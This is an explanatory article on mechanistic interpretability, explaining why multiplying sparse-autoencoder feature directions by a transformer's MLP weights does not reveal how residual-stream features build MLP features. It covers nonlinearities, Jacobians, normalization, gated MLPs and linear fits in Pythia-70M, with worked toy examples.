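# From residual-stream features to MLP features: why the weights alone do not give the circuit

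## Features, dictionaries and the question of how one feature is built from others

A transformer language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. It does this through layers of arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, are learned in training. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what those layers compute. Much of this work starts from features, which are directions in the network's internal vectors that match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a phrase inside parentheses. Researchers can now find many features, but it is harder to work out which earlier features produce a given one, especially when the computation runs through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the two kinds of layer in a transformer.

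### The residual stream and the MLP

For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Attention layers, which move information between token positions, alternate with MLPs, which work on each position separately. Every layer computes a vector from the stream and adds it back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) therefore treat the stream at any depth as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own, so a layer's output stays in it unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

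The MLP's own contribution to that sum is

MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the stream vector. The matrix W_in has one row per neuron, and there are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Multiplying x by W_in and adding the bias b_in gives each neuron's pre-activation. The function φ then acts on every pre-activation separately, and W_out projects the results back down to the width of the stream.

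Everything in this formula is linear except φ. One common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Another is GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It maps 2 to about 1.95, −1 to about −0.16, and −2 to about −0.05. Without φ, the two matrices could be multiplied into one, and the MLP could compute only linear functions of the stream.

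Most transformers also normalize the stream before each layer. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division is a fixed linear or affine map, which one can fold into W_in and b_in beforehand. The division scales the whole vector by a single factor that changes from input to input. So when two features feed the same neuron, the ratio of their contributions per unit of activation stays fixed, but the size of both relative to the neuron's bias varies with the input.

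### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons are mostly poor units for interpreting a network, although they look like the natural ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation for such mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap.

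In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, a network with a ReLU on its output stored additional features in overlapping directions, which a purely linear network never did.

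A regular pentagon illustrates the trade-off. Five features are represented by unit vectors pointing to its corners, 72 degrees apart, and each feature's reading is the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the two far corners read −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes every false reading and leaves 0.69 for the true one. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, they each read only 0.19, while feature 2, which sits between them, reads 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only feature 2 has a nonzero reading, although it was inactive. This is interference, and superposition is useful only if features that interfere this way are rarely active together.

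Sparsity is also what makes it possible to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained after the fact, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used on the residual stream, the encoder and decoder are

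c = ReLU(M x + b)

x̂ = Mᵀ c = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Each row of M is one feature direction f_i, and the coefficient c_i is that feature's strength on the current input. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The rows of M have unit length because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

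For MLP layers, Cunningham and colleagues kept more features live by using separate matrices for encoding and decoding. Bricken and colleagues also use separate matrices. They compute a feature's activation as ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e), where x is now the vector of neuron activations, and reconstruct x as b_d plus a sum of decoder directions. Each feature therefore has an encoder row, which determines when it is active, and a decoder column, which is what it contributes to the reconstruction. Their most closely studied dictionary has 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons, and they trained it on 8 billion activation vectors.

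An "MLP feature" can be a dictionary feature of the neuron activations, halfway through the layer, or of the MLP's output after W_out. Both come after the nonlinearity φ.

These dictionaries are approximations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model whose stream has 512 dimensions, with its reconstruction, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 25 to 40. Their MLP dictionaries did worse. Many features never activated, and in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector, so the error is not simply noise. A circuit drawn only between features is therefore incomplete. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on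 whether features are the model's real units or a convenient description of it, though they found that similar features recur in a second model trained from a different random seed.

### Feature circuits, local and global

A feature circuit is a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges measure how strongly an earlier feature raises or lowers a later one. Cunningham and colleagues drew one for a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M that is active inside parentheses and predicts a closing parenthesis. They sampled 20 contexts in which the feature's activation reached at least half its maximum over their dataset. Then they removed each feature of the previous layer in turn, reran the model, and ranked the removed features by how much the parenthesis feature's activation dropped. They repeated the procedure on the top-ranked features to get a tree reaching back through the layers.

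This is good causal evidence about those 20 contexts, but it doesn't cover contexts outside the sample that activate the feature, and by design it ignores those in which the feature is only weakly active. The method also takes a lot of compute. With a dictionary of 1,024 features, twice the width of Pythia-70M's residual stream, one target needs more than 20,000 passes through the model. Each edge joins residual features in successive layers, so it spans both attention and the MLP and doesn't show what happened inside the MLP.

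*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) distinguishes explaining why a model behaves as it does on a specific example, a local account, from reasoning about the model more broadly, a global account. A global account holds for every input, so the weights are the obvious place to look for one, since they do not change between inputs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) compares the hope of understanding a network from its weights to reading a computer program.

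Such a reading would need no dataset. A trigger that turns up once in a billion tokens would appear in the weights alongside the common ones, which is attractive to anyone worried about rare behaviour. It would also take only a few matrix multiplications instead of thousands of reruns.

### Where the weights do give the connection

For part of the network this already works. Suppose a later component takes in the stream through a fixed vector r, so that the quantity it receives is r·x. Writing x as a sum of features gives

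r·x = c₁(r·f₁) + c₂(r·f₂) + … + (the dictionary's error term)

The number r·f_i is the connection. If it is 0.5 and feature i has coefficient 3, the feature contributes 1.5, whatever other features are active. In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues call such products between any two layers virtual weights. They are computed by multiplying the matrix with which the first layer writes to the stream by the matrix with which the second reads from it, however many layers lie between. If we ignore normalization, the same arithmetic applies to the direct path from a feature to the encoder of a dictionary further up the stream, or to the pre-activation of an MLP neuron.

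The last MLP layer of a model is especially convenient to analyze because only a linear map separates it from the logits. Bricken and colleagues used this in their one-layer model, where they multiplied the decoder direction of an MLP feature active on Arabic script by the MLP's output weights, then by an approximation of the normalization, and then by the matrix that produces the logits. Most tokens got values near zero, and a small, separate group with high values consisted of Arabic characters and the byte fragments the tokenizer uses to build them.

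Even so, they list ways such weights could overstate a feature's role. The contribution might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, other features might already have made those tokens very unlikely, or the approximation of the normalization might be poor. To check, they removed the feature on real text, and predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, as expected from the weights. This supports using the weights to find what an MLP feature does downstream, but it doesn't explain what activated the feature.

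### The step through the MLP

Take a dictionary on the neuron activations, and let e_j be the encoder row of MLP feature j and β_j its bias, with the dictionary's centring folded in. Ignoring normalization, the feature's activation is

g_j = ReLU(e_j · φ(W_in x + b_in) + β_j)

The inner part is still easy, because W_in f_i lists how much one unit of residual feature i adds to each neuron's pre-activation. But e_j acts on the output of φ, and how much the addition changes that output depends on the neuron's existing pre-activation, which depends on the other active features. Under ReLU, adding 2 to a pre-activation of −5 leaves the output at 0, while adding 2 to a pre-activation of +5 raises the output by 2.

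Multiplying e_j by W_in f_i leaves out φ, although it gives one number for every pair of residual feature and MLP feature, as a table of connections would. Elhage and colleagues warned in 2021 that GELU prevented them from carrying their linear expansion through MLP layers. Their alternative was to understand how the model computes and uses individual neurons, but they reported little success in finding neurons they could interpret.

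Features in superposition can still make real use of φ, even though spreading a feature's input over many neurons may move each one so little that φ is nearly a straight line over that range. *Some additional SAE thoughts*, a forum note by a researcher who had worked on an early SAE paper, points out that when a feature is spread over n neurons, scaling its input up by √n recovers the original nonlinearity. A unit vector spread evenly over n neurons gives each of them 1/√n, so the scaling restores the full input to every one. This works as long as few features are active at once. Whether a particular distributed feature makes real use of φ has to be measured.

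The dictionaries offer little help in showing how one feature is built from others. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues note that researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, which makes it hard to follow information from one layer to the next. Paulo (2025) objects that SAEs compress activations and do not model what a component such as the MLP does to them. One response is to use transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input.

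This problem came up in 2023, in the comments on the forum post announcing the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. One commenter praised the parenthesis circuit and asked for work on how features compose in terms of the weights. Someone replied that the nonlinearity had made it hard to find a weight-based approach. They explained that one can learn a dictionary for the residual stream and another for the middle of the MLP, but one cannot straightforwardly multiply the residual features by W_in to find the matching MLP features.

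The respondent thought it should be possible to find residual features that are sufficient to activate an MLP feature, though not to find every such combination from the weights alone. A footnote added that the residual features should be scaled to the activations they reach on their strongest real examples. This is sensible, since a feature set to ten times any value it ever takes could activate almost anything, but it means the method no longer uses only the weights. To find the features that matter in practice, the respondent suggested methods that run the model on a dataset, and was interested in multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient, despite knowing little about that method. The gradient is the rate at which the target changes as the feature changes.

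## Why multiplying feature directions by the weights does not give the connections

### The full map and the naive product

Let D be the matrix whose columns are the residual feature directions f₁, f₂ and so on, and let c be the vector of their coefficients on one input. The stream is then Dc plus the dictionary's error. Let E be the matrix whose rows are the encoder rows e_j, and β the vector of the MLP features' biases. If we set aside the error and normalization, the earlier formula for one MLP feature becomes, for all of them at once,

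g = ReLU(E φ(W_in D c + b_in) + β)

This holds for a dictionary of the neuron activations. For a dictionary of the MLP's output, W_out comes between E and φ, and b_out joins the biases:

g = ReLU(E W_out φ(W_in D c + b_in) + E b_out + β)

The forum post *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs* describes this chain as a series of linear maps and two nonlinearities. Consecutive linear maps combine into one, which leaves four steps: a linear map, φ, another linear map, and ReLU.

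The naive product N collects the numbers e_j · W_in f_i, which leave out φ, for all pairs of features:

N = E W_in D (for output features, N = E W_out W_in D)

If φ returned its input unchanged, one unit of residual feature i would raise the pre-activation of MLP feature j by N_ji on every input.

Much of the calculation does split up by feature. Write P for W_in D, so that P_ki is what one unit of residual feature i adds to neuron k. The neuron's pre-activation is

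z_k = b_k + P_k1 c₁ + P_k2 c₂ + …

In the sum for z_k, each term after the bias is one feature's share and doesn't depend on the other features. The pre-activation of MLP feature j is also a sum, β_j + E_j1 φ(z₁) + E_j2 φ(z₂) + …, but each term after its bias belongs to a neuron. Since φ(u + v) generally differs from φ(u) + φ(v), we can't split φ(z_k) into shares that each depend on only one residual-stream feature.

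*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) treats the two halves of an MLP in GPT-2 Small differently for this reason. It splits each weight matrix into simpler units. The units of the output matrix combine linearly after GELU, so the analysis only looks at how their contributions correlate. The units of the input matrix combine before GELU, and for those it measures how far pairs depart from additivity in context. For two contributions u and v arriving at a neuron whose pre-activation is otherwise z, a standard measure is

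φ(z + u + v) − φ(z + u) − φ(z + v) + φ(z)

This expression is zero when the two effects add. Take ReLU with u = v = 0.8. If z is 1, the expression is 2.6 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 1 = 0. If z is −1, each contribution alone leaves the neuron at 0, but both together bring it to 0.6, so the expression is 0.6. There is also no natural way to divide that 0.6 between u and v, because whichever is added second appears to produce all of it.

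*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that beginning with a linear map does not make an MLP linear as a whole. People sometimes say that an MLP performs a "linear read" of the residual stream, which is accurate for P but misleading for N.

### One matrix for every input

If one number per pair of features is too much to ask for all inputs, calculus supplies one for each input. The chain rule has three factors here. A small change in c_i changes z_k by P_ki, a small change in z_k changes the neuron's output by the slope φ′(z_k), and a small change in that output changes the pre-activation of MLP feature j by E_jk. Multiplying these and summing over neurons gives the matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian:

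J = E diag(φ′(z)) W_in D

Here diag(φ′(z)) is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. The dictionary's final ReLU sets row j of J to zero whenever MLP feature j is off. Apart from that, J differs from N only by the slopes. But z depends on every active feature, so the slopes do too, and J varies from input to input.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson et al., 2025) derives this matrix for a pair of dictionaries, one on the MLP's input and one on its output, with W_out inserted after E. With about 32,000 features on each side, the full matrices for a batch of 1,000 tokens would have around a trillion entries. The dictionaries keep only the k largest activations per token, with k = 32 in the main experiments, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries are nonzero for a given token. This makes the calculation feasible, but those entries describe only that token.

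Part of the connection can still be constant. If the later dictionary describes the residual stream after the MLP, and not just the MLP's output, features also reach it directly, bypassing the MLP. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for how sparsely SAE features interact, computes the Jacobian in this case as the sum of the two paths. The direct path contributes ED, which is the same on every input, and only the path through the MLP involves the slopes.

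With ReLU, each slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, so N equals the derivative of the pre-activations only when the input turns on every neuron with a nonzero term in the sum. With GELU, the slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. At a pre-activation of −1 it is −0.08, so a small increase in the pre-activation slightly lowers the neuron's output.

Averaging J over a dataset replaces each slope in a ReLU layer with the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is on. If that fraction were the same number p for every neuron, the average would be pN, and the naive product N would rank connections correctly on average. But some neurons are on more often than others, and a given sparse MLP feature is far from active on most inputs in the dataset. The relevant fractions are those among the inputs that activate the feature or nearly do, and N doesn't contain them.

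*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of how an intervention's result is limited to the input tested. An intervention on one input can show that a residual-stream feature for Polish surnames helps activate some MLP feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames would help activate it on another input.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes the dependence without derivatives by writing a layer with input matrix W and no bias as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For ReLU, the modifier m(x) is 1 for each neuron with a positive pre-activation and 0 for the others. For other activation functions, its entries are φ(z_k)/z_k. The modifier equals the derivative for ReLU but not in general. For GELU at −1, for example, the ratio is 0.16 while the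 slope is −0.08. If we knew how the residual features determine m(x), only linear operations would remain to be explained. But the only general formula for m(x) already contains φ(z), the quantity we want to explain.

Sharkey concludes that the way standard MLPs construct features is "non-decomposable". A residual feature's contribution depends on all the others in a way that no sum can express, whereas a sum over pairs is enough in a bilinear layer, which multiplies the outputs of two linear maps and has no φ. "Non-decomposable" may be slightly too strong for a ReLU layer. Neuron k is on exactly when P_k1 c₁ + P_k2 c₂ + … is greater than −b_k, so one can read the full condition for a single neuron from the weights and bias. But a layer can have thousands of neurons, each with its own condition, and no single number per pair of features can replace all of those conditions.

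### Two features worked by hand

Take one ReLU neuron that receives two residual features with weight 1 each and has a bias of −1.5. An MLP feature copies the neuron's output, so with coefficients a and b its activation is

ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

The naive product N gives both residual features a weight of 1, which suggests that either one can activate the MLP feature. But suppose neither coefficient ever exceeds 1. If a = 1 and b = 0, the activation is ReLU(−0.5) = 0, and the same is true if a = 0 and b = 1. If both are 1, the activation is 0.5, so the MLP feature computes AND. If the two residual features never occur together in real text, the MLP feature never activates, and both weights of 1 represent connections that have no effect.

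The opposite failure needs two neurons. Both receive a with weight 1. Their biases are 0 and −1, and the MLP feature's encoder has weights 1 and −1 on them:

ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1)

The activation equals a when a is between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for any larger a. A network could use this to turn a graded quantity into something close to yes or no. The naive weight is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, so N shows no connection, even though a alone determines the feature's activation.

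| Toy feature | Input | Activation | Slope with respect to a | Naive weight of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | a = 1, b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | a = 1, b = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1) | a = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1) | a = 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The slopes are better than the naive weights, but they can miss the effects of larger changes. At a = 3, the clip feature has a slope of 0, yet removing a would take its activation from 1 to 0. At a = 1 and b = 0, the AND feature also has a slope of 0 with respect to b, yet raising b to 1 would switch it on. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a Jacobian entry near zero implies only that a small change in the residual feature has no effect.

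Both naive weights are wrong because they describe the response to a at activations the residual feature may never reach. As a grows without limit, every ReLU neuron whose input increases with a eventually switches on, whatever its bias, and the slope settles at the sum of E_jk P_ki over those neurons. In these two examples, a doesn't lower any neuron's input, so the final slope equals the naive weight. The AND feature responds to a alone with a slope of 1 only once a passes 1.5, and a never gets that high. The clip feature has levelled off by then.

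The naive weight can even have the wrong sign. For ReLU(a) − 3 ReLU(a − 5) it is −2, but the activation rises with a slope of 1 as a goes from 0 to 5. If a stays below 5 on all real text, the connection is excitatory, but N shows it as inhibitory. Neurons that a residual feature pushes down add another error, because they are off for large a and contribute nothing to the slope, but the product still includes their weights.

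### Features spread over many neurons

An MLP feature that copies one ReLU neuron is the easy case. Raising the neuron's input never lowers its output, so N at least has the correct sign. But Dunefsky and colleagues point out that SAE features are typically dense combinations of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

In a ReLU layer, N_ji is the sum of the terms E_jk P_ki over all neurons, while the slope on one input is the sum over only the neurons that are on. If the terms mostly share a sign, the sum over any large subset also has that sign, and a strong naive weight probably reflects a real effect. If positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the total is a poor guide to the sum over the subset.

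A rough baseline treats the terms as independent random numbers with mean zero and equal spread, unrelated to which neurons are on. The correlation between the naive weights and the true slopes is then the square root of the fraction of neurons that are on, or 0.71 if half are on and 0.32 if a tenth are. Trained weights are far from random, so the real correlation could be higher or lower, but the baseline shows that N can be informative about the typical connection and still be unreliable for any particular one.

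Many residual features also contribute to each neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines this in a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, using a crosscoder, which is a dictionary that describes several layers at once. A feature's share is again its coefficient times what one unit of the feature adds to the neuron. Averaged over neurons, layers and inputs, the largest share made up 30% of the total in absolute value. In the middle layer, keeping only the largest contributor at each neuron preserved 10% of the full reconstruction's benefit to the model's predictions. For most neurons, therefore, the largest contributor is not enough to determine what the neuron does.

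Some of this mixing comes from the dictionary, not the model. Penalizing the smaller shares during training raised the largest from 30% to 60% with essentially no increase in reconstruction loss. The paper's interaction measure also treats every share except the largest as a source of error. This overstates the interaction at a ReLU neuron well above zero, where all the shares pass through and add.

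Interactions at a neuron are often lopsided. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1, one feature adds 5 to it and another adds 0.1. The second feature has no effect without the first, because the neuron stays off, but the first has almost the same effect with or without the second. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses an asymmetric measure for this reason to study interactions between components of an MLP's input matrix. Many of the interactions it plots lie within a single component or involve a relatively small number of highly interacting ones. If the same is true of residual features, the slopes may depend mainly on a few strong features. But these components are pieces of a weight matrix, not SAE features, and one of the model's MLP layers had particularly many interactions.

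### What biases and normalization add

N contains neither b_in nor β. ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1.5) have identical naive weights, although with coefficients of 0 or 1 the first is active when either residual feature is, and the second only when both are. Adding the bias to the table of weights helps, but it isn't enough either. *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs* gives the example

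ReLU(2.1a + 1.5b − 4)

If the residual features reach 1.5 when active, they contribute 3.15 and 2.25. Neither exceeds the threshold of 4 alone, but their sum does, so the unit computes AND. If the features reach 3, they contribute 6.3 and 4.5. Either is now enough, so the unit computes OR with the same weights and bias. Determining which function the unit computes therefore requires the range of each coefficient as well as the weights and the bias.

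When all of these are available, static analysis can work. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks to evaluate Boolean formulas. They found that a network computes the AND of two inputs as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − b) on each neuron in a group. The two inputs have matching patterns of weights on that group, and the bias is large enough that one input by itself doesn't activate the neurons. For several networks with one hidden layer, they recovered the whole computation from the weights and biases alone. This is good evidence that a nonlinearity doesn't by itself make weights unreadable. But the inputs were 0 or 1 by design, and the groups of neurons must not overlap much. A residual feature has no built-in range, so we have to run the model on text to find its typical size.

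The division in normalization also changes the size of the contributions relative to the bias. If s is the factor it divides by, then

z = W_in D c / s + b_in

When a = b = 1 and s = 1, the AND feature has an activation of 0.5. Adding an unrelated feature can enlarge the stream enough to raise s to 1.5. The contributions from a and b then total 1.33 instead of 2, while the bias stays at −1.5, so the neuron switches off even though the unrelated feature's naive weight into it is exactly 0.

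Many recent models use RMS normalization, which divides the stream by s, the root mean square of its entries, without subtracting the mean. Its Jacobian, (I − x̂x̂ᵀ)/s, also changes with the stream. Here I is the identity matrix and x̂ is the stream vector scaled to unit length. A small change along the stream's current direction disappears, and changes perpendicular to it are divided by s. The x̂x̂ᵀ term is usually minor for a feature that makes up little of the stream. Training the earlier dictionary on the MLP's normalized input avoids this step, but the dictionary's features are then no longer plain directions in the residual stream.

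### Gated MLPs

So far each neuron has had one row of input weights. Most current open models have two. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU, a gated design. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write one such neuron, without biases, as

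h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the normalized stream. Swish is a smooth function similar to GELU that multiplies its input z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It maps 2 to about 1.76 and −1 to about −0.27. Another common design, GeGLU, has GELU in its place.

Even without the curvature of Swish, the neuron would multiply two weighted sums of the same features. Suppose residual feature a enters only through w_gate and b only through w_in, both with weight 1. The neuron outputs 0 when a = 2 and b = 0, 0 when a = 0 and b = 2, and 3.52 when both are 2. Multiplying the feature directions by W_in shows b and omits a, and multiplying them by the gate weights does the reverse. Neither product shows that the output here is zero unless both features are active.

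The derivative of the neuron's output with respect to c_i, with q_i = w_gate · f_i and p_i = w_in · f_i, is

Swish′(w_gate · x) q_i (w_in · x) + Swish(w_gate · x) p_i

The first term contains w_in · x, which can be negative, so a residual feature that opens the gate can raise the neuron's output on one input and lower it on another. Gerstner and Schütze stress that a gated neuron can add its output vector to the stream in one context and subtract it in another. A slightly negative gate also reverses the sign, because Swish then outputs a small negative value.

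They also note that reversing the signs of both w_in and the neuron's output weights leaves the neuron's effect on the stream unchanged. In the naive product, the neuron's term through the output weights and w_in keeps its sign because the two reversals cancel, but its term through the output weights and w_gate changes sign. The gate product can therefore indicate that a residual feature excites an MLP feature through that neuron in one network and inhibits it in another, even though the two networks behave identically.

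Gerstner and Schütze nevertheless learn something from the weights alone, by computing the cosine similarities between each neuron's gate, input and output vectors in 12 models. In one of their hypothetical cases, the input vector w_in and the output vector both match the prediction of the word "review", and the gate vector matches the expectation of a verb. When the residual stream indicates that a verb is coming, this neuron strengthens any existing tendency towards or against "review". This description works because it includes the condition that a verb is expected, which a single connection strength cannot express.

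### When the multiplication is safe

The simplest case where multiplying by the weights works is an MLP feature that depends on one residual feature through a single ReLU neuron with no bias. SAE coefficients are never negative, so for a positive weight w and any coefficient a, ReLU(wa) = wa, and doubling a doubles the activation. GELU does not scale this way, since it maps 1 to 0.84 and 2 to 1.95, which is more than double.

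With many ReLU neurons and no biases, the response to one residual feature on its own is still proportional to its coefficient, but the constant is e_j · ReLU(W_in f_i) instead of the naive weight, because the neurons that the feature pushes below zero output 0. With biases, one can compute e_j · [φ(W_in f_i c_i + b_in) − φ(b_in)] over a range of c_i to get a response curve. This needs no text and takes φ into account. It would have revealed both toy errors, because the curve for the AND feature stays at 0 up to a = 1, and the curve for the clip feature rises and levels off. It can't show how the response changes when dozens of other features are active, which is the normal situation in a language model.

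The other safe case is a change that leaves every ReLU neuron in its current state, on or off. The slopes then stay fixed, so J exactly predicts the change in the MLP features' pre-activations. In the AND example with a = b = 1, lowering a to 0.8 lowers the activation from 0.5 to 0.3, as the slope of 1 predicts. Lowering a to 0.4 turns the neuron off, so the activation is 0 rather than the −0.1 that the slope predicts. GELU has no sharp threshold, so the prediction is only approximate, and it is most accurate for neurons whose pre-activations are far from zero.

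The width of these regions on real text has to be measured. Farnik and colleagues report that when they vary one residual feature and hold the others fixed, most of the responses are close to linear. J is therefore a good guide to larger changes on the same input. N can still be wrong, because a response can be linear on each of two inputs but have a slope of 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

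## Measuring how far the map is from linear

The naive product is inaccurate to the extent that the neurons' slopes vary, and we have to measure how much they vary in a trained model. The map could be "linear" in two senses. A single matrix might predict the MLP features from the residual features on every input. Or, on one input, an MLP feature might follow a straight line as one residual feature varies and the others stay fixed. Neither implies the other, and researchers have tested both in small models.

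### One matrix fitted to many inputs

An early attempt to fit a single matrix is *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs*, which Logan Riggs, Sam Mitchell and Adam Kaufman posted in December 2023. They took dictionaries of the residual stream before the MLP and of the MLP's output, in layers 1 to 5 of Pythia-70M. They then trained four kinds of function to predict the MLP features' activations g from the residual features' coefficients c:

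- linear: g ≈ Wc
- linear with a ReLU: g ≈ ReLU(Wc)
- one hidden layer: g ≈ W₂ ReLU(W₁c)
- one hidden layer with a final ReLU: g ≈ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁c))

Biases didn't reduce the error, so the fits omit them. The final ReLU made little difference in any of the model's layers, but the hidden layer did make a difference. The useful comparison is therefore between the linear map and the network with a hidden layer and no final ReLU, which stands in for the real MLP. Neither fit uses the model's own weights.

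The hidden-layer network predicted better on average. To find out how many features were responsible, they subtracted the network's error from the linear map's error for each MLP feature, normalized the difference by the size of the layer's activations, and counted the features for which the result was below 0.001.

| Layer | MLP features with a gap below 0.001 | Largest gap | Second-largest gap |
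|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.140 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.337 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.053 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 1.556 | 0.012 |

Layer 5 has the highest share of features that a linear map fits well, but it is also one of the two layers where the linear map did relatively worst on average. A single feature probably accounts for the poor average, since its gap is more than 130 times the next largest.

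The threshold behind these encouraging percentages is hard to interpret, and the post calls it somewhat arbitrary. It suggests choosing one instead by adding noise to the layer's activations and measuring how much the model can tolerate before its predictions get worse. Sparse dictionaries also contain many rare features, and these can pass the test even when the linear map does not usefully predict them. For example, if an MLP feature is active on one token in 10,000, at strength 3, its mean squared activation is 0.0009. Before normalization, even a fit that always predicted zero would therefore come within 0.001 of a perfect one.

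Squared error exaggerates the importance of features that activate very strongly. An error of 10% on an activation of 100 contributes 100 to the squared error, while the same relative error on an activation of 1 contributes 0.01. The post identifies ten of the 20 features with the largest gaps in layers 1 to 4 as outlier features, which activate very strongly on the first few tokens of a text and on its first delimiter, such as a full stop or a line break. A feature's high rank may therefore reflect the size of its activations as much as its nonlinearity.

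Some of these outliers may not be stable features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report that extremely large activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. That direction has no unique sparse decomposition, so each training run builds it from different features. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. When they removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the share of the top 50 that matched rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. If Pythia-70M's dictionaries have this problem, repeating the regression with the correction would show whether the nonlinear outliers remain.

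### Two connections from the fitted map

To get connections a person could read, Riggs and his co-authors refitted the linear map on the features that had passed the test, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. One MLP feature in layer 1 came out as

0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

where each word stands for a residual feature that is active on that token. On one example the "former" feature has a coefficient of 9.4, so it contributes about 2.4. The post describes the result as a weighted OR, and the MLP feature is indeed active on all three words, about half as strongly on "young" as on "former".

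If two of the inputs were active together, though, a sum would add them, while an OR would give the same output as for one. This hardly ever happens in the text because a token can't be both "former" and "old". The linear fit is therefore good partly because of how English works, and we can infer little from it about what the MLP would do if both features were active.

The other example, also from layer 1, has a negative weight:

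0.68 × "said" − 0.21 × "said" after a quotation mark

The MLP feature is active on words like "said" when no quotation mark precedes them, which the post describes as "A and not B". In the example shown for the second residual feature, deleting the quotation mark lowers that feature's coefficient from 5.1 to zero. A coefficient of 5.1 subtracts about 1.1 from the fitted sum, enough to cancel a coefficient of up to 1.6 on the first feature. If the first feature's coefficient were above 1.6 after a quotation mark, the sum would stay positive, so the logical description depends on the usual range of both coefficients. It may well hold on real text, because almost all of the first feature's strongest examples are without a quotation mark.

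Both examples are among the layer's easier features. The features with the largest gaps had dense connections to the hidden units of the fitted network. In layer 4, the worst of them had 112 weights above 0.1, compared with 9 for the median feature. The hidden units were also hard to interpret in layer 3, where only one of the 30 examined in the post had a single clear meaning. In layer 1, about 80% did.

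### Why a good fit is not the naive product

If one matrix predicts most MLP features well, it is tempting to conclude that the naive product would have done the same. But the two matrices have different origins. Without a sparsity penalty, the linear map with the smallest squared error is

W = E[g cᵀ] (E[c cᵀ])⁻¹

where E is the average over the dataset. The matrix E[c cᵀ] records how often, and how strongly, pairs of residual features are active together. The fitted weights depend on it throughout, while the naive product doesn't contain it at all.

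If a and b are always either both 0 or both 1 in the dataset, the earlier AND feature, ReLU(a + b − 1.5), is always 0 or 0.5, and a linear map with a weight of 0.25 on each residual feature fits it exactly. These weights differ from the naive weights of 1 and 1 because they reflect both the threshold and the fact that the two features always occur together. If only one of the two features is 1, the fitted map predicts 0.25, but the true activation is 0.

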